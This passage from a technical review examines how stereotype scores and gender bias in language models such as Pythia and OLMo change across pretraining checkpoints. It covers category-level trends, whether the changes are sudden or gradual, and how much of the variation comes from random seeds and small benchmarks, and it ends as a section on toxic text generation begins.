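- Models trained on texts with clearly different associations acquire the same stereotypes.
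- A bias grows long after the model has learned the relevant words, with no change in the text.
- A model learns rare associations before common ones.
- A model consistently favours one group in sentences whose other words have no particular link to it.

OLMo 2 provides a hint of the third. In the early-training run, the disability score had reached 75% by step 5,000, the same as at the end of pretraining. The gender score was 62% at that step and ended at 65%, although words for men and women are surely far more common than words for disabilities. This is not a serious objection, because there are only 65 disability pairs and a few strongly worded items could produce the same result.

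*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) scores Pythia models from 70M to 12B for fairness on sentences without gender-related wording, and the scores show no steady trend with model size. Running such sentences through the pretraining checkpoints would help separate a general preference for male words from learned associations. If the preference for male words appeared by step 1,000 in these sentences too, word frequency would be the more likely cause.

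### What the overall score hides

The CrowS-Pairs total combines nine named kinds of bias and a handful of miscellaneous pairs. In the 1B OLMo 2 they followed quite different paths:

| Bias type | Pairs | Step 0 | Step 10,000 | Step 130,000 | End of pretraining | Final assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or colour | 508 | 53% | 56% | 58% | 59% | 56% |
| Gender | 320 | 57% | 60% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
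| Nationality | 216 | 38% | 46% | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| Socioeconomic status | 190 | 47% | 68% | 63% | 71% | 71% |
| Religion | 111 | 21% | 34% | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 28% | 41% | 43% | 44% | 41% |
| Age | 91 | 34% | 49% | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 43% | 60% | 67% | 63% | 71% |
| Disability | 65 | 52% | 74% | 75% | 75% | 71% |
| All pairs | 1,677 | 46% | 55% | 58% | 60% | 60% |

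The scores for disability and socioeconomic status rose by more than 20 points in the first 10,000 steps. The gender score rose by only eight points over all of pretraining, and the nationality score was still rising after step 130,000. So the claim that bias appears in the first few percent of training fits the total score better than it fits some of the categories.

By the end of pretraining, the model favoured the stereotyped sentence in 228 more pairs than at the start. Socioeconomic status accounts for 45 of these, race for 35, nationality for 32, and gender and religion for 25 each. A study of gender alone would therefore have missed almost nine-tenths of the increase.

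A large category can also dominate the overall score, so a change in that category can look like a general change in bias. Pythia 1B's overall score fell from 43.6% at step 0 to 38.7% at step 32, a net loss of 82 pairs. The race category lost 82 pairs over the same steps, and the changes in the other categories cancelled out.

At the end of pretraining, the scores for religion and sexual orientation were both below 50%. Averaging them with the 75% score for disability gives a moderate figure that doesn't represent any of the three categories.

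Scores are harder to follow across checkpoints in categories with few sentence pairs, such as physical appearance. After step 130,000, the physical appearance score moved between 60% and 71%, a difference of only eight pairs. It also varies more between random seeds than the score for any other named category. Race and gender have more pairs and steadier curves.

### Do larger models pick up more bias?

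Biderman and colleagues report that larger Pythia models finish pretraining with higher CrowS-Pairs gender scores. They suggest that larger models learn the correlations in their training text better, including the biased ones. But on WinoBias, the multiple-choice test of pronouns and occupations, they suggest that larger models show less stereotyped bias because these models can learn more complex relationships between pronouns and jobs.

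If greater capacity explains both a rise on one test and a fall on the other, it cannot settle the matter. Both explanations are hypotheses. Biderman and colleagues also leave open whether the noise in the CrowS-Pairs curves reflects real changes in the models or an unreliable benchmark.

The later scores from Yahia and colleagues complicate the gender result further. Their ten 410M Pythia models average 58.5% on the gender pairs, and Pythia 1B scores 58.4%. The overall score rises from 51.3% for the 410M models to 55.9% for the 1B, but the increase comes from other categories, such as race (49% to 55%) and age (44% to 55%). The effect of size on gender scores may show up only across a wider range of model sizes.

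Comparisons between model families also reflect how much each model was trained. OLMo 2 1B finished pretraining almost four points above Pythia 1B, but it had trained on more than 13 times as much text. After 315 billion tokens, slightly more than Pythia's total, it scored 57.4%, 1.5 points higher than Pythia. That difference is within the margin of error, so the two families may be more alike than their final scores suggest.

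### After pretraining

Mid-training and post-training barely changed the overall score of the 1B OLMo 2. The score stayed between 58.2% and 60.3% during mid-training, and the finished assistant scored 59.7%, the same as the model at the end of pretraining.

The totals match partly because categories happened to move in opposite directions. Between those two points, the score for nationality rose by almost five points and physical appearance by eight, while race fell by three and disability by almost five. Sexual orientation rose from 44% to 48% in mid-training and dropped to 41% in the first stage of post-training. Most of these changes involve only a few pairs, but they show that individual categories can shift while the total stays level.

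Yahia and colleagues also compared the strength of models' preferences on StereoSet before and after post-training, measured by the mean log-probability difference. They tested OLMo 2 1B and two models from other developers, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Of nine comparisons covering gender, race and profession, only three had confidence intervals that excluded zero. All three were increases, of 8% for gender and 14% for profession in OLMo 2, and 10% for profession in Qwen2.5. These results show no sign that post-training removes the preferences these models learned in pretraining.

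Sentence probabilities may be a poor guide to how an assistant behaves in use. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) instead studies short life stories about people in 15 occupations, with or without a university education. The 7B OLMo 3 wrote these stories as a base model and again after each of three stages of post-training: training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

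Half of the 19,200 stories came from prompts that didn't state the person's gender, and a separate language model identified it from the text. This classifier was correct for 90.5% of the stories whose prompts did state the gender. In a preliminary check of 84 occupations, the base model already made a larger share of its characters women than US employment figures would suggest for nearly every occupation.

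Post-training raised the odds of a female character further, to 2.31 times the base model's odds after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If half of the base model's characters in an occupation were women, an odds ratio of 3.14 would raise that share to 76%. The confidence intervals for the three stages overlap widely, so the increase over the base model is much better established than the growth from one stage to the next. Some of the first increase may also come from the prompts, because the base model continued an opening sentence while the later versions followed an instruction.

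Occupations remained stereotyped by gender. Across all versions, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and only 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. If half the artists were women, 89% of secretaries and 0.6% of carpenters would be women. Even if the odds for carpenters tripled, fewer than 2% of them would be women. The overall share of women can therefore rise substantially while the model still generates almost all carpenters as men.

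Post-training also affected stories in which the prompt did state the gender. Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the content varied between stories written for the same profile. In the base model, stories about women varied slightly more than stories about men. Each stage of post-training made the stories about men considerably more varied but changed the variation in stories about women much less. By the end, stories about women were less varied than stories about men by about half a standard deviation. A count of stereotyped sentence pairs would not detect this gap.

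The example answers used in the first stage do not explain the shift towards female characters. They contain 7.7% more female words than male ones, a small difference for such a large shift, and most of their mentions of the 15 occupations refer to men.

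## Does bias arrive suddenly or gradually?

Bias appears suddenly in some published trajectories and gradually in others, depending partly on the measure and the axis of the graph. The overall stereotype score rises early in pretraining and then levels off. But in the 6.9B Pythia model, a gap between the answers "male" and "female" appears only in the second half of pretraining. This gap is weaker evidence than the early rise because it comes from one training run and one test of gender.

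### What counts as sudden

A change is sudden if a large share of it happens in a small share of training. To make this testable, researchers have to choose both shares before they look at the curve, such as half of the change within 5% of the steps. The choice of axis also affects the impression. Suppose that a stereotype score rises by two points every time the number of steps doubles:

| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
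|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% | 52% | 54% | 56% | 58% | 60% | 62% | 64% |

On a logarithmic axis, every doubling takes up the same width, so the curve is a straight line and looks gradual. On a linear axis, eight of the 14 points fall in the first eighth of the graph, and the same curve looks like a jump followed by a plateau. The change counts as gradual under the 5% rule, but would count as sudden if the rule allowed 10% of the steps.

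A logarithmic axis also compresses late changes. The last 63,000 steps of a Pythia run take up 44% of a linear axis but only about 5% of a logarithmic axis that begins at step 1. A slow drift over those steps would look like a sudden change at the right-hand edge.

Training steps may be a misleading unit, because the optimizer can move the weights further in some steps than in others. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how masked models learn syntax, checked for this by replotting its results against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting weights and the total distance they had travelled, and found that the transition was abrupt by all three measures.

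Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use a numerical score for sharp changes between models of increasing size. It also works for checkpoints:

emergence score = ± (highest value − lowest value) ÷ √(median of the squared changes between neighbouring points)

The sign is positive if the highest value comes after the lowest. In the table, the range is 14 points and every change is two points, so the score is 7. A perfectly steady climb always has a score equal to the number of intervals, which is also 7 here. But if researchers measured the same curve at step 1,000 and then at every multiple of 16,000, the score would be about 19 over eight intervals. The score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the checkpoints are.

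### The late gap in Pythia 6.9B

Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, followed gender bias through the pretraining of two Pythia models, with 160M and 6.9B parameters. They used WinoBias sentences in which it is clear whom the pronoun refers to, and wrote two questions for each, with "male", "female" and "not specified" as the answer options. An invented example is "The mechanic greeted the receptionist and gave her the keys." One question is about the receptionist's gender, and the right answer is "female". The other is about the mechanic's gender, which the sentence does not give, so the right answer is "not specified".

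They measure performance by Average Rank. For each prompt, they rank every token in the vocabulary by its probability and note the position of the correct answer. If the correct answer comes second, fifth and twentieth in three prompts, the Average Rank is 9. Lower is better, but a few very bad ranks can dominate the average.

Average Rank is useful for weak models. The accuracy of Pythia 160M stayed close to zero throughout training when the right answer was "female", but its Average Rank worsened until about step 85,000, improved until about step 100,000 and then worsened again.

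Their measure of fairness is Jensen-Shannon Divergence by Parts (JSD-P), which shows how far the model's probability for one option is from the ideal. They first rescale the probabilities of the three options so that they add up to 1. For a given option, P is the model's probability, and Q is the ideal probability, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. M is the average of P and Q. Then

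JSD-P = ½ × [Q × log(Q ÷ M) + P × log(P ÷ M)]

averaged over the prompts, with the first term counted as zero when Q is 0. Suppose that a model gives "male" a probability of 0.6 when it is the right answer, and gives "female" only 0.3 when that is right. With base-2 logarithms:

- For "male", M is 0.8, and JSD-P is ½ × [0.322 − 0.249] = 0.04.
- For "female", M is 0.65, and JSD-P is ½ × [0.621 − 0.335] = 0.14.

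The gap of about 0.1 shows that the model handles "male" answers better. For a wrong option, JSD-P is half the probability the model gives that option. If the model gives "male" a probability of 0.2 when the right answer is "not specified", the JSD-P for "male" is 0.1.

In Pythia 6.9B, the results for "male" and "female" diverged after about step 80,000 of 143,000, when the model had read 168 billion tokens. Average Rank improved for "male", and the model became more confident in correct "male" answers than in correct "female" ones. This is better evidence that the gap began late than it is for Patel and colleagues' claim that biases can emerge suddenly, because the gap could have grown gradually over the remaining 63,000 steps, or 44% of the run.

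The gap also isn't a direct measure of occupational stereotypes. For the Average Rank results, Patel and colleagues used sentences that fit the stereotype, so a model that relied only on stereotypes would do well on both "male" and "female" questions. Doing better on the "male" questions suggests a general preference for that answer.

They repeated each measurement five times with the answer options in different orders. The difference between "male" and "female" was statistically significant after about step 80,000 (p < 0.01). The repeats reduce the effect of any preference for an option's position. But all five use the same trained model, so they can't show whether the difference would appear in a second training run.

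Patel and colleagues suggest stopping training early, at about step 80,000. This would reduce the JSD-P gap between the two answers from 0.73 to 0.05, which they describe as a 92.5% increase in fairness, but would also lower accuracy on LAMBADA by 1.7%. The absolute size of the gap is unclear. With base-2 logarithms, their published formula can't give more than 0.5 for a correct answer, so 0.73 must be on another scale.

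A small gap means only that the model does about equally well, or equally badly, on both answers. Performance on "male" improved after step 80,000, so early stopping keeps the gap small partly by giving up that improvement. The performance loss may also be larger than 1.7% on tasks other than LAMBADA.

On questions where the right answer was "not specified", the 6.9B model put more probability on the two gendered answers than the 160M model did, especially on "male". This difference was significant throughout training, whereas the gap between correct answers first appeared at step 80,000.

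Patel and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used one dataset and one model family, Pythia. Pythia is a research suite, so commercial models may behave differently. WinoBias treats gender as binary and takes its stereotypes from US employment statistics. Stopping training early works around the bias without removing its cause, and it might worsen other kinds of bias, which they did not measure.

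### Can the metric create a jump, or hide one?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many apparent jumps in ability come from the metric. Suppose a task requires five correct tokens in a row, and a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the tokens are independent, its chance of getting all five right is 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and then 59%. The model's per-token accuracy improves at a constant rate, but its score on the task rises slowly at first and then quickly.

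Multiple-choice scoring can have a similar effect, because a rise in the right answer's probability doesn't change the score until that answer becomes the most probable option. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps involved either multiple-choice scoring or an exact match with the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. Their argument concerns models of increasing size, but the same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints.

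A stereotype score is also all-or-nothing for each sentence pair, so a gradual change in the model can look sudden. This is less likely with hundreds of varied pairs, because they are unlikely to all flip at the same time. The risk is greatest when every item depends on the same preference.

That may explain the sudden early shift towards male words that van der Wal and colleagues found in the small Pythia models. If male words go from slightly less probable than female words to slightly more probable in every sentence, their co-occurrence result jumps from 0% to 100%, even though the probabilities have hardly changed. The team also tested only four checkpoints around the shift, at steps 128, 256, 512 and 1,000. They used ten seeds at each size, so the timing is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but a graph of the log-probability differences would be better evidence that the shift was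 abrupt.

In Pythia 6.9B, the all-or-nothing metric had the opposite effect and hid a change. Patel and colleagues compared JSD-P, a continuous measure, with stereotype accuracy, the all-or-nothing WinoBias score that Biderman and colleagues had used. Around step 80,000, JSD-P clearly changed direction, while stereotype accuracy kept declining slightly with no visible break. (Patel and colleagues interpret the decline as a small increase in bias, which is correct only if the score was already below 0.5.) The late change therefore can't be an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, because it appears only in the continuous measure.

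Tests of ability provide similar evidence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluates intermediate checkpoints on exam questions in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval). Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve once the model's prediction error fell below a certain level. The improvement may still be gradual over time, because prediction error falls slowly late in training and a model may take many steps to cross that level.

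Other evidence favours gradual change. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Sun and Wang's analysis of two sets of leaderboard results, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models. They found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But they compared thousands of different finished models, which could easily hide a jump within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that a steep accuracy curve is weak evidence of a sudden change and recommends continuous measures taken inside the model.

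### Sudden changes inside a smooth average

An average can also change gradually when each of its parts changes suddenly. For example, a model tested on 100 sentence pairs might switch abruptly on each one from preferring the less stereotyped version to preferring the stereotyped one. If it switches on one pair every 1,000 steps, its stereotype score rises in a straight line for 100,000 steps.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, looked for such changes in ordinary text. They trained a 124M-parameter model five times, with different starting weights and data orders, and saved 222 checkpoints from each run. Across these checkpoints, they tracked the surprisal of one million individual tokens, each in its own context. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives a token, so an increase of one bit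 means the probability has halved.

The average error fell smoothly, but many individual tokens had sudden rises or falls in surprisal. Some of the models' predictions became much worse and later recovered. Of 269 tokens with low final surprisal but a large increase during training, 92% had a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits, which cut their probability to less than a fifth of its earlier value.

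The timing was consistent across runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Because the text came in a different order in each run, a particular batch can't explain a change that recurs at the same point. Chang and colleagues conclude that models can learn some things only after reaching a certain state, perhaps because those things depend on earlier learning.

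They also define a token's age of acquisition as the point, on a logarithmic scale of steps, at which its smoothed curve first gets halfway from chance to its best value. Researchers could date each sentence pair in a bias benchmark the same way, using the difference between the log-probabilities of its two sentences. If most pairs changed at about the same time, there would be a stronger case for calling the bias sudden than if they changed one at a time.

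Even the curve for a single token may combine several changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate them with a method called POLCA. They choose directions in the space of the model's weights, estimate how much movement along each direction changes the loss (the prediction error) on each example, and group examples whose losses change at similar times. To date the start of a breakthrough in a curve f, they find the step t at which this quantity is largest:

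[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here Δ is a fixed number of steps, and the formula finds where the curve accelerates most. If a bias score at five evenly spaced checkpoints is 50, 51, 52, 57 and 58, the formula picks the third checkpoint, where its value is largest, at 5 − 1 = 4. It picks a step even on a noisy curve with no real breakthrough, so it can't prove that a sudden change happened, although it can date one that did.

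Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a 9M-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, they could not isolate those that required carrying a digit, which made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, such examples made up 97% of one group. More than a third of the POLCA groups had breakthroughs after the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. A 40M-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia also had hidden breakthroughs, many of which corresponded to grammatical patterns.

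These models are tiny, and the arithmetic experiment took measurements every 20 steps. For most of training, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a brief change in a bias might start and end between two of them. The results show that a smooth total is weak evidence of gradual learning, but they don't show that social biases develop in hidden jumps.

### The early plateau and the late gap

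The late gap seems to conflict with Yahia and colleagues' finding that stereotype scores rose early and then changed little. They found this pattern in both Pythia 1B and OLMo 2, so the model family alone can't explain the difference.

Model size may be part of the explanation. Biderman and colleagues found another late change that was largely absent from the smaller Pythia models. After step 65,000, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions about terms common in their training text. But size can't be the whole explanation, since stereotype scores rose early and then plateaued in the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models, just as they did in the 1B model.

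"Late" also means a different number of tokens for each model. The gap in Pythia 6.9B began after 168 billion tokens, which is only 4% of the way through pretraining for the 1B OLMo 2. This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because most of the rise in OLMo 2's stereotype score came even earlier, in the first 20 billion tokens.

The difference in tasks is probably more important. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of complete sentences, while Patel and colleagues asked a question with three possible answers. A model can associate "nurse" with "she" long before it can answer questions about a sentence. The late gap may have opened when Pythia 6.9B began to learn the question format and learned it better for "male" answers. The sentence tests also cover stereotypes about many groups, so a change in one gender preference would barely affect their total scores.

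Patel and colleagues also studied only one run of the 6.9B model, and the largest Pythia model trained with multiple seeds has 410M parameters. The change might come from the text in the training data around step 80,000, or from the learning rate, which was by then more than halfway through its decline.

Researchers could test most of these explanations with published checkpoints, although Biderman and colleagues complain in their 2026 position paper that research on gender bias has yet to build on such suites. The most useful tests would be:

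- **Both tasks on the same checkpoints.** If the log-probability differences for gender pairs in Pythia 6.9B also grow after step 80,000, the plateau is partly an effect of counting pairs. If they stay flat, the two tasks measure different things.
- **Sentences that contradict the stereotype.** A model with a general preference for "male" would still do better when "male" is the right answer. A model with stronger occupational stereotypes would get worse at both answers.
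- **The same questions for the 7B OLMo 2.** A gap that opened near 168 billion tokens, or about step 40,000, would point to the amount of text. A gap that opened just past the middle of the run would point to the learning-rate schedule.
- **A second 6.9B run.** The Pythia 6.9B model trained on deduplicated text is the closest available substitute. Researchers could also resume the original run from about step 70,000 with the remaining text in a new order. If the gap still opened near step 80,000, the particular text at that point would be an unlikely cause.

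## How much of a bias curve is noise or the luck of the random seed?

Ten runs of the 410M Pythia model that differed only in their random seed finished within four points of one another on CrowS-Pairs. On the pairs about physical appearance alone, they finished up to 19 points apart. So the overall score is fairly repeatable, but many of the finer-grained results are not.

A bias score can vary because the benchmark has too few sentences, because the model shifts from one checkpoint to the next, or because two runs used different seeds. Adding sentences helps with the first problem, averaging over checkpoints helps with the second, and only more training runs help with the third.

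### Too few test sentences

The pairs in a benchmark are a small sample of all the pairs that its designers could have written. If a model would favour the stereotyped sentence in a share p of all such pairs, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score near 50% on 300 pairs, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 300), or 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.7 points, either way. For the 72 CrowS-Pairs items on physical appearance, it extends more than 11 points either way. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs.

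This interval shows how far the score might change if the test used other sentences of the same kind. It is a poor guide to whether the model changed between two checkpoints, because researchers score both on the same sentences. The scoring is deterministic, so any change in the score means the model's preference switched on some pairs.

A tighter test, called McNemar's test, looks only at the pairs that switched. Suppose b pairs switch towards the stereotype and c pairs switch away from it. If the model has no overall tendency to move either way, each switch is like a coin toss, and the difference between b and c will exceed 1.96 × √(b + c) only about 5% of the time.

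For example, a rise from 50% to 55% on 300 pairs is a net gain of 15 pairs. If 20 pairs switched towards the stereotype and 5 switched away, the rise is statistically significant, because 15 exceeds the threshold of 1.96 × √25, or 9.8 pairs. If 60 switched towards it and 45 away, the threshold is about 20 pairs, and the same rise is not significant.

A reader who has only the two totals must treat them as coming from separate sets of sentences, which raises the threshold to 24 pairs, or 8 points. This in effect assumes that half of the pairs switched, which is very unlikely between neighbouring checkpoints. Comparing checkpoints pair by pair avoids this assumption but requires the result for every pair. The test can still make a change look more certain than it is if many pairs share the same words and switch together.

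### Movement from one checkpoint to the next

In the early-training run of OLMo 2 1B, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 56.4% at step 32,000 to 59.6% at step 33,000, a net gain of 54 of the 1,677 pairs, then fell to 57.4% at step 34,000. The rise is not statistically significant if the two scores are treated as separate samples. But both checkpoints were scored on the same pairs, and in a pair-by-pair comparison the rise would be significant as long as the model's preference switched on fewer than about 760 of them. So the model probably did change, but most of the rise had disappeared 1,000 steps later.

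These changes shrink later in training. Between steps 20,000 and 36,000 of that run, the score changed by an average of 1.4 points from one checkpoint to the next. During mid-training, with checkpoints still about 1,000 steps apart, the average change was 0.4 points, probably because the learning rate was much lower.

Van der Wal (2026), in *Taking a Step Back*, a doctoral thesis on measuring bias, suggests using late checkpoints to test a benchmark's reliability. A model's weights should hardly differ between 99% and 100% of training, so a reliable bias score should hardly differ either. Pythia 1B's score was rather unstable in a similar check. It was 54.1% at step 137,000 and 55.9% at step 143,000, the end of the run. Across the last seven checkpoints that Yahia and colleagues tested, the average was 55.3% and the standard deviation 0.9 points, so the final score depended partly on when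 training stopped.

A benchmark that is noisy within one run also tends to be noisy between runs. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten 1B models that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in data order. They measured a benchmark's noise within a run as the standard deviation of the run's last few scores divided by their mean. Across benchmarks, this within-run noise accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from starting weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order.

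A team with only one run can therefore estimate which of its benchmarks are noisy. The result doesn't show that noise within a run is as large as noise between runs, and the benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics and code, not bias. Heineman and colleagues also found that averaging scores over several checkpoints made comparisons between models more reliable.

### Pronoun ratios in BERT and RoBERTa

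Results for individual test items vary far more than totals do. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (Tang and Jiang, 2022) showed this for BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in missing words. Tang and Jiang gave the models sentences such as "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions, and divided the probability of "he" in the gap by the probability of "she". A ratio of 1 means the two words are equally likely.

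RoBERTa's prediction error had levelled off by about step 50,000 of a million. Tang and Jiang looked only at the second half of the run, where they expected little change. For each profession, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the ratio's standard deviation across these checkpoints divided by its mean. It ranged from 0.21 to 0.95. If the average ratio were 4, the standard deviation would be about 0.8 for the steadiest profession and 3.8 for the least steady.

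The ratios were about as steady for professions that were rare in books as for common ones, and they were not much steadier where the model was surer that the missing word was a pronoun.

The BERT analysis used five runs with different seeds, averaged each profession's ratio over the second half of training, and compared the runs in pairs. The correlations were only about 0.60, which means that one run's ratios account for roughly 36% of the variation in another's. Averaging over checkpoints should have removed much of the short-term movement, so most of the remaining disagreement probably comes from differences between the runs themselves.

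The ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" exaggerates some changes. If the probability of "she" falls from 2% to 1% while "he" stays at 90%, the ratio doubles from 45 to 90, although the model strongly favours "he" both times. Some researchers also correct the ratio for a model's general preference for "he", which they estimate from a sentence with both the pronoun and the profession blanked out. Tang and Jiang found that this correction made the fluctuations look more different from seed to seed, because an estimate from a single sentence is unstable.

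### Ten seeds of Pythia 410M

Yahia and colleagues have the best evidence on how seeds affect next-token models. They tested 40 checkpoints from each of the ten 410M Pythia runs, and all ten curves had the same early rise and later plateau. At the final checkpoint, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. Total CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, but scores for physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. Depending on the seed, a single run could therefore suggest anything from a slight lean against physical appearance stereotypes to a strong lean towards them.

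The spread for physical appearance amounts to only 14 of 72 pairs. The table compares each standard deviation with the value expected if each pair's result in each run were an independent coin toss, weighted to match the average score. The last column shows how far apart the scores of two single runs must be for seed luck to be an unlikely explanation.

| Bias type | Pairs | Standard deviation across seeds | Expected from coin tosses | Gap needed between two runs |
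|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 72 | 5.91 | 5.83 | 18.9 |
| Disability | 65 | 3.91 | 5.55 | 12.5 |
| Age | 91 | 3.85 | 5.20 | 12.3 |
| Nationality | 216 | 2.48 | 3.38 | 7.9 |
| Race or colour | 508 | 2.25 | 2.22 | 7.2 |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 6.9 |
| Religion | 111 | 1.74 | 4.61 | 5.6 |
| Socioeconomic status | 190 | 1.53 | 3.53 | 4.9 |
| Gender | 320 | 1.31 | 2.75 | 4.2 |
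| All CrowS-Pairs | 1,677 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 3.9 |
| All StereoSet | 2,106 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 2.7 |

The physical appearance scores vary about as much as 72 coin tosses would, so the small number of pairs is enough to explain their spread. In most other categories, the scores vary much less than coin tosses would, presumably because many pairs have the same result in every run.

### How large a gap between two runs means something

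Suppose that a researcher trains one model on ordinary text and another on filtered text, with one seed each. If s is the standard deviation across seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s. For a 95% threshold, the usual multiplier is 1.96. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of s, so a multiplier of 2.26 is safer:

2.26 × √2 × 1.21 ≈ 3.9 points on CrowS-Pairs

For StereoSet, the same calculation gives 2.7 points. With five seeds on each side, the CrowS-Pairs threshold would fall to about 1.7 points.

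These thresholds assume that both models vary with the seed as much as Pythia 410M does, which is a guess for larger models, and that the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. They also assume that the researcher chose the comparison in advance, because the largest gap among many runs will often pass the threshold by luck. A gap that passes may still not hold for a different set of sentences.

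Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models of 1B parameters, each trained with a different data recipe and, in their analysis, one seed. Many of the gaps they discuss are too small to rule out seed luck:

- Keeping only the top 10% of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Both changes fall short of 3.9.
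- A mixture of 75% DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus, and 25% Dolma 1.7, a corpus from several sources, scored higher on StereoSet than either corpus alone. The gaps were 1.6 and 2.5 points, short of 2.7.
- Removing any of several sources from Dolma 1.7 raised the physical appearance score. All of these comparisons use the same full Dolma 1.7 run, so one unusually low score in that run could produce every increase.

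The data recipe seems to affect the overall CrowS-Pairs score. Scores for the 25 recipes spanned 7.75 points, whereas 25 runs differing only in seed would typically span about 4.8. The lowest score, 52.0%, came from a model trained on the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier rated most educational. That is 7.2 points below the model trained on all of DCLM-Baseline, well over the threshold, although the gap on StereoSet was only 2.0 points. For physical appearance, the standard deviation was smaller across recipes (3.9 points) than across seeds (5.9), so these runs provide no evidence that the choice of text affects that score.

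### Unreliable tests or different models?

Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the variation in their gender measures to unreliable benchmarks. Tang and Jiang argue instead that gender bias itself depends on the random seed and on when training stops, as well as on the architecture and training corpus. Van der Wal's thesis leaves both explanations open.

Two of the ten Pythia runs support the view that seeds can produce genuinely different models. Training loss spiked in seeds 3 and 4, and van der Wal and colleagues found that both runs ended with unusually low accuracy on ability tests. These runs also have the two lowest CrowS-Pairs scores, and seed 4 has the lowest StereoSet score. Without them, the standard deviation on CrowS-Pairs falls from 1.21 to 0.73 points. But they probably stood out because their language ability was weaker in general, not because of a separate difference in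 bias.

The other eight runs fit the reliability explanation better. If some seeds produced more biased models, roughly the same seeds should score high on both benchmarks. Instead, seeds 1 and 2 have the highest CrowS-Pairs scores and the lowest StereoSet scores of the eight. The correlation across these runs is −0.57. Eight runs are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they show no sign of the expected positive one. Yahia and colleagues also found that the ranking of the seeds kept changing during training.

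Race scores are harder to explain by unreliability alone. They vary across seeds about as much as they would if each of the 508 pairs were an independent coin toss. Many pairs probably have the same result in every run, which should make the scores vary less than that, so this suggests that race pairs tend to switch together. A run that makes the name of one group slightly more probable could shift the results of many pairs in the same direction. That would be a real difference between the models, but not necessarily in stereotyping. With only ten runs, the pattern could also be chance.

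The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Tang and Jiang studied individual professions and the Pythia results are mostly total scores. Runs can have similar totals but differ on many individual items, even in ordinary ability tests. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to compare how models trained with different seeds answered two sets of science questions. Kappa settled at about 0.5, although accuracy was similar across nearly all seeds. A single run is therefore reasonable evidence of a model's overall stereotype score, to within a few points, but weak evidence that models of its kind associate a particular profession with men.

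Researchers could test the two explanations more directly by randomly splitting each bias category in half and scoring all ten seeds on both halves. If the seeds that score high on one half also score high on the other, the differences between seeds are real. If not, the benchmark is too noisy to rank them. To separate the effects of starting weights and data order, researchers could use six other 160M runs that van der Wal and colleagues released. Three of these change only the data order, and three change only the starting weights.

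## How does toxic text generation change over pretraining?

In a 7B model from AI2's first OLMo family, the worst continuations of toxic prompts became more toxic early in pretraining and then stayed at about the same level. The worst continuations of harmless prompts hardly changed. There is much less evidence here than on stereotypes. These results come from seven checkpoints of one training run, none from the first 20 billion tokens.

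### Seven checkpoints of OLMo 7B

In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 7B at step 5,000, at every 100,000 steps from 100,000 to 500,000, and at the end of pretraining. They used about 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a subset whose toxicity scores did not differ significantly from those of the full set. They generated 25 continuations per prompt from each checkpoint, using nucleus sampling with a 90% cutoff and a temperature of 1, which neither sharpens nor flattens the model's probabilities.

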